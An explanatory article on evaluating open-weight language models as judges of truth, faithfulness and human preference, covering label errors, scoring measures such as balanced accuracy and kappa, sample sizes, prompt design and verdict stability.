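# Open-weight language models as judges of factuality and human preference

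## What a judge model does and which labels it is tested against

A judge is a large language model that grades text. It receives an instruction, such as "decide whether this statement is true", along with the text to grade and sometimes a document to check it against, and returns a verdict. A person may have written the text, but more often another language model did. Companies use judges to compare versions of a chatbot and researchers use them to score experiments, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. The word "judge" refers to the model and its instructions together, since the same model can return a different verdict on the same text if the instructions change.

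According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a judge typically receives the text to be judged, the kind of verdict wanted, the criteria and sometimes a reference. The reference can be a source document that the text should follow, or a reference answer, which is a correct answer shown alongside the one being graded. Another survey, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), writes judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate texts and R is the result. Judging is pointwise when the judge gives a single candidate a score or a label like "true" or "false", and pairwise when it picks the better of two candidates or declares a tie.

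Pointwise and pairwise verdicts do not always agree. A judge that scores one answer 5 and another 4 may still pick the second when it compares them side by side, and it may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Pairwise judging also requires many more comparisons as the number of systems grows. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. People who want to know which answer readers like tend to use pairs anyway, while those who need an absolute grade, such as a mark for a student's work against a rubric, grade one text at a time. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes the same distinction. Questions about truth usually take the pointwise form.

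### Where the practice came from

Several groups were already trying language models as judges when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the practice systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, had six chatbots answer them, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 matched the human choice 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

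Zheng and colleagues tested the judge against human preference, and they acknowledged that this single measure does not separate accuracy, relevance and creativity. GPT-4 judged mathematics badly, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out separately. GPT-4 was also a closed model, which outsiders could use only through its owner's servers.

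### Why people choose open-weight judges

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, regardless of its licence or what its developer discloses about the training data. By convention, "mid-sized" means roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, which includes Google's Gemma 2 9B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The main attraction of an open-weight judge is that a downloaded model stays the same. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for picture captions, used only open judges, mainly because companies update and withdraw hosted models, which makes results impossible to reproduce later. The researchers also needed the probability that the judge assigned to each possible score, which hosted services reveal only in part.

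Another reason is privacy. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a test of long professional documents, raises it for healthcare, law and education, where sending text to an outside server may be unacceptable. Organisations in these fields could run an open-weight judge themselves, and two papers suggest its judgements would often be close to a closed model's. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), Qwen3 judges with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with the closed models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 80% of verdicts, and the 32-billion version on more than 85%. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), scores from Qwen3-32B correlated at 0.88 with those from the closed GPT-4.1-mini. Both papers compare models only with each other here, so these checks could miss mistakes that the models share.

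An open judge is not always cheaper than a closed one. Under the cost formula in *SLMJury* (2026), the bill for a hosted judge grows with the number of texts and the length of every prompt and verdict, and a large evaluation can require hundreds of thousands of verdicts. But small closed models have become very cheap. In *JudgeArena* (2026), a thousand verdicts cost $4.16 with an open Qwen3.5 model of 122 billion parameters and $0.36 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. The comparison is harsh on open judges because that Qwen model is well above mid-sized, but it is still worth calculating the cost before choosing an open judge purely to save money.

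### One fact, three verdicts

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's chatbot about Kilimanjaro, which is in Tanzania, close to the Kenyan border. The company could use a judge model to check the chatbot's work in any of three ways.

A tester could show the judge the bare statement "Kilimanjaro is in Kenya" and ask whether it is true. The judge is then assessing truthfulness, which is a statement's agreement with the facts. The correct verdict is "false", and testers use it as the gold label, the answer they treat as right when they grade the judge.

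Or the chatbot may have been working from a brochure that reads, "Kilimanjaro is 5,895 metres high, and most climbers allow a week." The chatbot tells the customer, "It's 5,895 metres high, and it's in Tanzania." The judge sees the brochure and the reply, and must decide whether the reply is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in it. Although the reply is true, the gold label is "not faithful" because the brochure doesn't mention Tanzania.

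Finally, the customer writes, "I've always dreamed of climbing Kilimanjaro in Kenya. Good idea?" One answer reads, "What a wonderful dream! Kilimanjaro is in Kenya's most beautiful corner, and you'll remember the sunrise all your life." The other reads, "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania, so check the visa rules there, and allow a week." Most of the annotators the company pays to compare answers pick the cheerful one. Their choice is a preference label, so a judge that picks the accurate answer is marked wrong on this item.

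| Question put to the judge | "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania" | "Kilimanjaro is in Kenya" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Yes | No |
| Does the brochure support it? | No | No |
| Did annotators prefer the answer containing it? | No | Yes |

A brochure that wrongly put the mountain in Kenya would reverse the results in the middle row, so the false statement would pass and the true one would fail. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, gives another example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is correct but unfaithful to the passage.

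Researchers have often blurred these terms, partly because "hallucination" can mean either an untrue statement or an unsupported one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji and colleagues, 2022) ties faithfulness to the source and factuality to world knowledge, but notes that earlier work treated the source as the fact, which removes the distinction. The confusion also affects test sets. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that surveys of hallucination and surveys of factuality both cite the test set HaluEval.

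*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction precisely for short factual questions. It treats an answer as a set of claims and compares them with a reference. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it fails only if the reference contradicts a claim or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. Both rules give the same label to a correct answer with no added detail, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They give opposite labels to a correct answer with a true detail that the reference omits, such as the Tanzania reply.

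That case is common because chatbots elaborate and reference answers are short. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness, then ran an older type of model that checks only whether the reference supports the answer. On the 300 answers from Llama 3 8B, the model's labels differed from the person's 156 times, and in 155 of those cases the model rejected an answer that the person accepted.

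People's votes between chatbot answers follow accuracy only loosely. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers. Another language model had scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. They estimate that, other things being equal, a typical voter prefers an answer that scored 7 to one that scored 3 in 73% of cases, but a 10 to a 7 in only 57%. An answer that is one standard deviation longer wins in 60% of cases. About 16% of users appear to give accuracy no weight, though errors in the accuracy scores may explain some of that.

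Whether people prefer the more agreeable answer depends on who is asked. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes choose a convincing answer that agrees with their misconception over a truthful correction. The overall preference for validation is small, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how far each answer validated the user's claims. The more validating answer won 28% of Arena comparisons, and the less validating one won 20%. In Community Alignment, a set of judgments from five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. When moral claims were plainly invalid, Arena voters leaned strongly towards validation, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it.

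### Where gold labels come from

For preference, the gold label has to come from annotators, because no other source can establish what people like. The label records which answer someone chose, and that answer may not be correct. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of votes on chatbots that search the web, makes this point explicitly. Three experts who reviewed 100 of those votes agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, where chance would give 50%. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's own voting site, acknowledges that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

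Annotators also label truth and faithfulness, which should not depend on their opinions, but a text's style can bias these labels. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked models to write some answers assertively and others cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive text. More careful procedures do better. Valjakka and colleagues let their annotators consult outside sources, and two annotators working independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

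An answer key lets test builders label each new item without relying on an annotator's opinion. A mathematics problem has a known final answer and a programming task has tests that the code must pass, so a script can mark any number of model answers as right or wrong. The key can still contain errors, and test builders who reuse it copy those errors into their labels.

Labels can also come from how an item was built. For example, a program could make false statements about mountains by swapping the country in true ones. Every altered sentence would be labeled "false" without anyone reading it, even if the program had replaced "Tanzania" with "East Africa" and the sentence was still true. RM-Bench, a test of preference judging, uses a more careful version of this method for its chat questions. GPT-4o writes an answer, a model inserts factual errors into a copy, and people check the result.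 The original counts as the better answer.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for bad labels in seven test sets by running 114 models on them. Stronger models normally match the label more often than weaker ones, so they flagged items where the stronger models matched it less often. A further check with GPT-5.4 found 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or debatable. They flagged fewer than 1% of items in the sets that rely on mathematical answer keys, but 32% in the hardest chat portion of RM-Bench. In that portion, the answer labelled better is terse and the other is long and detailed but contains a planted error, and the terseness can make an answer worse than the error does. In one flagged item from another set, the answer labelled better claims that Japanese business etiquette expects women to take the lead in meetings.

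### What a wrong label does to a judge's score

Suppose a test has two possible labels and a fraction e of its gold labels are wrong, at random. A judge whose true accuracy is a will score a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, because it earns credit when it and the label are both right and when both are wrong. With 10% bad labels, a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and a perfect judge scores 90%. Random label errors therefore lower good judges' scores and narrow the gaps between them.

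*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used machine-learning test sets. The rate can be much higher for dialogue. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 160 replies from BEGIN, a set for testing faithfulness, and found 21% of the labels wrong. One label marked the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported, although the source passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

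After Nahum and colleagues corrected the labels in BEGIN and three other datasets, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% and that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 62% to 68%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a small model that they had trained on the uncorrected labels, fell from 76% to 73%, and its rank dropped from second to eighth out of nine. It had presumably learned some of the mistakes in those labels, and repeating them had raised its score on the uncorrected test.

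Ambiguous items also distort judges' scores. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items that test whether a judge can tell if a document supports a statement. They found that 6.7% had wrong labels and another 9.1% had no clear answer. When they fixed the wrong labels and removed the unclear items, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 66.9 to 78.1 on macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives both labels equal weight. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this task, improved less and fell from second to fifth place.

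These gains probably slightly overstate how accurate the general-purpose models are. In both studies, people re-read only the items on which language models had disagreed with the original label, so wrong labels that the models agreed with went uncorrected, and the models still got credit for them.

A high score can also come from agreeing with wrong labels. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict preferences, agreed with the label on 78% of the preference items they had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developer has not released the training data, so Land and Bikel could not tell whether the model had seen those test items or had learned the same tendencies that produced the wrong labels.

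## Scoring a judge against labelled examples

Testers run a judge on items that already have gold labels and count how often its verdicts match them. The same verdicts can look good on one measure and worthless on another.

For a yes-or-no question, the tester first picks one label as the "positive" class, here "true". A true positive (TP) is then a true statement that the judge calls true, and a false negative (FN) is a true statement that it calls false. A true negative (TN) is a false statement that it calls false, and a false positive (FP) is a false statement that it calls true. The common measures combine these counts:

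- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "true" verdicts that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true statements that the judge recognises.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of false statements that it recognises.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines precision and recall.
- Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2.
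- Cohen's kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the gold labels each use every label.

### Two judges with 80% accuracy

Suppose 800 of 1,000 test statements are true. One judge answers "true" every time, while another is right on 80% of the true statements and 80% of the false ones.

| Measure | Always answers "true" | Right on 80% of each class |
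|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision, with "true" as positive | 80% | 94% |
| Recall, with "true" as positive | 100% | 80% |
| F1, with "true" as positive | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1, with "false" as positive | 0 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, although one of them ignores the statements. F1 is even more misleading, because it omits true negatives and so gives that judge the higher score when "true" is the positive class.

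The judge with a kappa of 0.49 correctly calls 640 statements true and wrongly calls another 40 true, so it answers "true" 68% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.608) / (1 − 0.608) = 0.49. For the judge that always answers "true", chance agreement is 0.8, the same as its accuracy, so its kappa is 0.

Macro F1, the average of the two F1 scores, does separate these judges, at 0.44 and 0.74. But it also depends on the proportion of true and false statements in the test. With 500 of each, the judge that is right on 80% of each class would have a macro F1 of 0.80 instead of 0.74, though its accuracy on each class would be the same.

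### Balanced accuracy or kappa

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy on the grounds of what people do with a judge afterwards. Usually they want to compare chatbots by how often each one does something, such as stating a truth. If a share x of a chatbot's statements are true, the judge will report a share of

y = recall × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

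If a judge has the same recall and specificity on two chatbots' text, the measured difference in how often they are truthful is the real difference multiplied by recall + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. With 80% recall and 80% specificity, J is 0.6. Chatbots that are truthful 90% and 80% of the time would appear to be truthful 74% and 68% of the time, so a gap of 10 points becomes 6. A judge that always answers "true" has a J of 0 and would make both appear truthful 100% of the time. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Neither measure depends on the proportion of true statements in the test.

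In one example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and the higher F1, but they call Judge A the better choice because it has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). The case for Judge A is weaker than they suggest. It shrinks real differences between chatbots less, but its extra false alarms make the measured rates noisier. At this rate of violations the two effects almost cancel, and the judges would be about equally good at detecting a small difference. A team that has to read every flagged response might well prefer Judge B.

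Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five chatbots in 75% of cases, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. These percentages may not hold for real judges, because half of the simulated judges were worse than chance and few real candidates are.

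They object to kappa for two reasons. Kappa measures consistency between two raters, and its correction for chance is irrelevant when the gold label is known to be right. It also changes with the mix of labels. A judge that is right on 80% of each class has a kappa of 0.60 when half the statements are true, 0.49 when 80% are, and 0.22 when 95% are. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a comparison of 21 judges, nevertheless recommends kappa as the main number to report, because raw agreement looks impressive even when much of it is due to chance.

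The disagreement over balanced accuracy and kappa is partly about what the gold labels represent. If the label is a fact, as it is for truth and usually for faithfulness, balanced accuracy is easier to interpret, especially when reported with the recall and specificity it averages. Kappa makes more sense when the label is a person's opinion and the tester wants to know whether the judge agrees with people as much as they agree with each other. In either case, kappas from tests with different mixes of labels are not comparable.

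Pairwise judging mostly avoids the problem of unbalanced labels. If the tester shuffles the order of the answers, "A is better" and "B is better" are about equally common as gold labels, so plain accuracy is enough. Shuffling is essential because a test that always puts the preferred answer first has only one gold label, so any judge that makes even one mistake gets a kappa of 0.

### Ties

A third label, "tie", complicates pairwise scores. Testers often drop the pairs that annotators labelled a tie, since neither answer was better, but they sometimes still include them in some figures.

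If "A", "B" and "tie" are equally likely, chance agreement is one third. A judge that matches the annotators 85% of the time then has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.78. Norman and colleagues report much lower kappas at that accuracy, such as 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the comparisons that Zheng and colleagues collected. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement on three balanced labels, but the formula does not support that explanation, because a kappa of 0.49 at 85% agreement requires chance agreement of about 70%.

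The more likely cause is that they left ties out of the accuracy but kept them in the kappa. They say they excluded ties from the agreement figure, and the numbers are consistent with this explanation. In the original study, including ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%. With three equally likely labels, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49.

For example, suppose annotators label 300 pairs "A", 300 "B" and 300 "tie". A judge that never declares a tie gets 85% of the "A" and "B" pairs right, choosing each equally often. Without the ties, its accuracy is 85% and its kappa is 0.70. With them, its accuracy is 57% and its kappa is 0.35. Either pair of figures describes the judge fairly, but reporting the 85% accuracy with the 0.35 kappa does not, because only the kappa includes the ties. A tester should also state whether a judge's own "tie" counts as an error when the annotators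 preferred one answer.

### Graded scores

When the verdict is a grade, say from 1 to 5, exact agreement treats a near miss as harshly as a complete reversal. Rank correlation asks whether the judge puts the answers in the same order as people do. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's rank in the two lists. It runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. If a judge ranks four answers as people do but swaps the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. The short formula holds only when no answers share a rank. Grades on a five-point scale nearly always produce shared ranks, so statistical software gives those answers their average rank and calculates an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks.

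Correlation of either kind does not detect a judge that is consistently too harsh. If people give four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the judge gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is perfect, even though every grade is one point too low. This may not matter when ranking chatbots, but it does when deciding whether an answer reaches a pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first filter. It compares 54 judges with three annotators on 1,994 answers, each graded 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Of the 36 judges whose Pearson correlation with the average human grade was at least 0.80, only 27 also agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, as measured by kappa.

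Weighted kappa penalises disagreements according to their size. With the usual quadratic weights, a grade two levels off counts four times as much as a grade one level off. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge that gave a five-level score matched the experts' combined grade exactly on 67% of 135 items, but it was more than one level off on just two, and its weighted kappa was 0.84.

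| Gold label | Main measure | Worth reporting beside it |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, faithful or not | Balanced accuracy | Recall and specificity |
| Which of two answers is better, in shuffled order | Accuracy | Results with and without ties |
| A grade on a scale | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa, average difference in grade |
| Opinions of several annotators | Kappa with each annotator | Kappa between annotators |

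### How many labels a test needs

A judge's score on a test is an estimate, and a different sample of items would give a slightly different one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard calculation. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval has a margin of 1.96 standard errors either side of p. At 80% accuracy, the margin is about 8 points with 100 items, 5 with 250 and 2.5 with 1,000, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

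Estimating balanced accuracy takes more labels when one class is rare. If 200 of the 250 statements are true and 50 are false, a judge that is right on 80% of each class has a margin of about 6 points on its balanced accuracy. The margin on its specificity is 11 points, because specificity is measured on only the 50 false statements. A tester who can choose what to label should look for more false statements. Collot and colleagues point out that this is often hard, because nobody knows which items belong to the rare class until they are labelled.

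Published tests are often about this size. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, checked its Qwen3-32B judge on 300 answers labelled by people. The judge was 92.67% accurate, with a margin of error of about 3 points. All 300 answers came from one model, GPT-5.2, so the margin does not cover the risk that the judge does worse on other models' answers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that researchers rarely justify the number of labels they collect and commonly label whichever items are convenient. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends drawing the items at random and labelling at least 30 for each condition. That minimum is for studies that combine human labels with a judge's verdicts. If only 30 items were used to test a judge's accuracy, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of 14 points.

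The formula also assumes that the items are independent. They are not if ten statements come from the same article or several replies rely on the same source, since a judge that misreads the article may get all ten statements wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the simple estimate. The remedy is to calculate the error from groups of related items rather than single items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) puts each question in several wordings, so it resamples questions rather than wordings. Running the judge again on the same items does not make the sample larger.

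### Comparing two judges on the same items

Suppose Judge A gets 200 of 250 items right (80%) and Judge B gets 212 right (84.8%). If they judged different items, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 6.7 points. The 4.8-point lead could easily be luck, because Judge B may have had easier items.

If both judged the same 250 items, the tester can compare them item by item. Most items are easy enough for both judges or too hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which is better. Say that only Judge B was right on 20 items and only Judge A on 8. The standard error now comes from the item-by-item differences d, each of which is 1, 0 or −1:

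SE = √(Var(d)/n).

That gives a margin of 4.1 points, so the interval for Judge B's lead runs from 0.7 to 8.9 points and excludes zero. McNemar's test, which uses only the 28 items on which one judge was right and the other wrong, supports the same conclusion. Those items split 20 to 8, and two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

Paired comparison measures the difference between two judges more precisely when they tend to fail on the same items. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and shared failures make the covariance positive. Miller calls this improvement "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general rule.

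Scoring both judges on the same items also reduces the number of labels needed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, can estimate how many items a comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. By the standard formula, telling a judge that is 80% accurate from one that is 85% accurate takes about 900 items per judge if each is scored on different items. If they share the items and exactly one judge is right on about 11% of them, as above, it takes about 340 items in total.

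Comparing more judges makes chance differences more likely. With ten equally good judges, about two of the 45 pairs will appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* adjusts for the number of comparisons. The same problem arises when a tester tries twenty prompts and keeps the best, because part of the best prompt's score is luck. That prompt needs a fresh set of labelled items for its final score.

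### Items with more than one reasonable label

Every measure so far assumes that an item has one right label. Kilimanjaro is 5,895 metres high, so "Kilimanjaro is 5,900 metres high" is true if the question allows rounding and false if it does not. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy, meaning that a single careful annotator could find both verdicts reasonable.

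Most tests make annotators choose one verdict even when more than one is reasonable, which loses information. If 60% choose "true" and 40% choose "false", the two groups may firmly disagree, or all the annotators may accept both verdicts and have picked one arbitrarily. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish these cases unless the instructions tell annotators what to do when more than one verdict is reasonable.

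This can lead a tester to choose the wrong judge. For example, people and a judge may both find a comment borderline, but people choose "toxic" to be safe while the judge chooses "not toxic". The test records a disagreement about the comment, although they differ only in how they break the tie. In one toxicity task, Guerdan and colleagues ranked Mistral Small second from last when they scored judges on forced choices, and first when they scored them on all the verdicts that a rater would accept. Across 11 tasks and eight models, they found that selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement gave one that performed up to 30% worse than the judge their own method selected.

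That figure is the high end of a range, and it is partly hypothetical. The researchers could ask the models for every acceptable verdict, but the people had been forced to choose only one. The researchers therefore simulated which other verdicts the people would have accepted, under various assumptions. The loss was small when the simulation assumed that people would seldom have accepted a second verdict.

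The simplest remedy is to make the question clearer, for example by adding "Treat heights rounded to the nearest hundred metres as true", or to offer a defined "maybe" option. If that is impossible, annotators can mark every verdict they find reasonable. The tester then compares the share of annotators who accept each verdict with the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it, and averages the squared differences. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of answer on 100 items worked almost as well as collecting them on all items. A clearer question will often be enough for truth and faithfulness, but it helps less with preferences because no instruction can settle which of two good answers a person should like.

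### Human agreement as a yardstick

No judge can match two people who often disagree, so testers commonly compare how well a judge agrees with people against how well people agree with each other. Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.80 between pairs of annotators. They counted a judge as human-like if its average kappa with the annotators was within one standard deviation of the human average. That standard deviation is very uncertain because three annotators make only three pairs.

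A judge's agreement with annotators has to be measured in the same way as the annotators' agreement with each other. Suppose that three annotators and a judge are each right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators will agree on about 75% of items, but the judge will agree with the annotators' majority vote on about 81%, because voting removes some individual errors. The judge would seem better than the annotators even though it is only as accurate as each of them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* favours its judges in this way, because it compares their agreement with the combined labels of five experts to the agreement between pairs of experts. It also reports the judges' kappas with individual experts, which range from 0.66 to 0.88 and are the fairer comparison.

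A judge can easily match the level of agreement between human annotators when that level is low. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a judge to decide whether chatbots held their position or gave in when challenged. On 30 items that two people labelled, the judge's kappa with them was between 0.41 and 0.47, and their kappa with each other was 0.40. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous borderline cases rather than to a systematic failure of the judge. That may be right, but with 30 items each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.3, and labels from people who agree so little cannot show whether the judge is accurate. Testing its accuracy would first require clearer instructions or more careful annotators.

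## Writing the judging prompt and checking that verdicts are stable

The writer of a judging prompt must choose the criteria, the labels, the reply format, the temperature and whether the judge reasons before giving its verdict. In pairwise judging, the writer must also choose the order of the answers. Accuracy measured with one set of choices may not hold for another.

A short pointwise prompt for truth might read as follows, with software replacing the words in braces:

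```
Decide whether the statement below is true.
Treat correctly rounded numbers as true. Ignore style and tone.

Statement: {statement}

Explain your reasoning in one or two sentences.
Then write TRUE or FALSE alone on the last line.
```

A pairwise prompt for preference might read:

```
Decide which of two answers most people would prefer.
Consider accuracy, usefulness and clarity.

Question: {question}
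Answer A: {first answer}
Answer B: {second answer}

Explain your reasoning in one or two sentences.
Then write A, B or TIE alone on the last line.
```

### Criteria and labels

Open judges appear to depend heavily on clear criteria. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B grade answers to open-ended tasks from 1 to 5, using a reference answer and a rubric written for each task. Its grades correlated with people's at 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.56 without the rubric, 0.58 without the reference answer, and 0.35 without either. For the closed GPT-4o, the correlation fell less without either, from 0.67 to 0.49. A rubric that described only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as one that described all five.

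Adding detail to the judging prompt can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models, including the open gpt-oss 120B and Qwen 3.8 27B, whether each of 600 answers to very hard questions matched a verified answer. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and the level of detail typically changed it by less than half a percentage point. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of the errors with a minimal prompt, but 52% with a long prompt containing rules and examples. The measured accuracy is probably slightly too high, because most of the gold labels came from agreement among the judges themselves.

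The labels should mean the same thing in every version of a prompt. In *JudgeSense*, a study of prompt wording, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report that they withdrew an earlier version of their test partly because the meaning of its labels varied. Most of its factuality prompts asked whether a text was correct, but one asked whether it contained errors. A judge that answered both questions correctly about the same text said "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and the test recorded a contradiction.

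Numerical scales can also carry unintended meanings. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for toxicity ratings on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, the judges' ratings were too high by an average of 0.31 points, probably because the judges read 0 as "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Scales from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 produced slightly smaller errors than seven-point scales.

### Reasoning, format and temperature

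Both sample prompts ask for the reasoning before the verdict, because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end and reasoning written afterwards can't affect the verdict. The measured benefit is small when the prompt is already detailed. Yamauchi and colleagues tested this only on GPT-4o. When the prompt included both a rubric and a reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments was 0.67 with reasoning and 0.66 without. When the prompt included neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.49.

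Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied how much their ten models reasoned internally before answering, and found almost no effect on accuracy. Those judges were given the correct answer, so they had little to work out. Neither experiment shows whether an open-weight judge can skip the reasoning when it has to establish the facts itself.

A fixed last line lets a script read the verdict, but models do not always comply. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked for a single label and could not read 11% of Qwen3 8B's replies on preference or 11% of Qwen3.8 27B's on factuality. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.4% on preference and zero on factuality. Some teams instead require JSON, a structured data format. Earlier research reviewed by Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that such format requirements tend to hurt open-ended reasoning but not classification, so a short explanation followed by a plain label is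 a reasonable default.

Software should never replace an unreadable reply with a default label. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the opening verdicts and the final ones. But their program recorded "A" whenever it could not read an opening verdict, and it kept no count of these cases, so the gain may have come from the debate or just from more readable replies in later rounds. Keeping every raw reply and counting the unreadable ones separately avoids this problem.

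Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next word. Temperature affects self-consistency, which is how often a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt. According to earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues, judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

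A judge running at temperature 0 can still give different verdicts on the same input, partly because a server may process the same request slightly differently each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that, at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B repeated its coherence rating for every summary it rated twice, while Qwen3 8B did so for only 73%.

Some randomness can help if the judge grades each text several times. Yamauchi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's correlation with human grades rose from 0.59 at temperature 0 to 0.64 when they averaged five random samples. Averaging allows grades between whole numbers, such as 4.4. Repeated votes between two answers help less, because a judge tends to make the same mistake each time. Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3 1.7B one, three and five times on each pair, and its accuracy rose only from 46% to 48%.

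### Order of the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, a tester shows the judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. One measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes. Another is how far the share of verdicts favouring the first position is from 50%.

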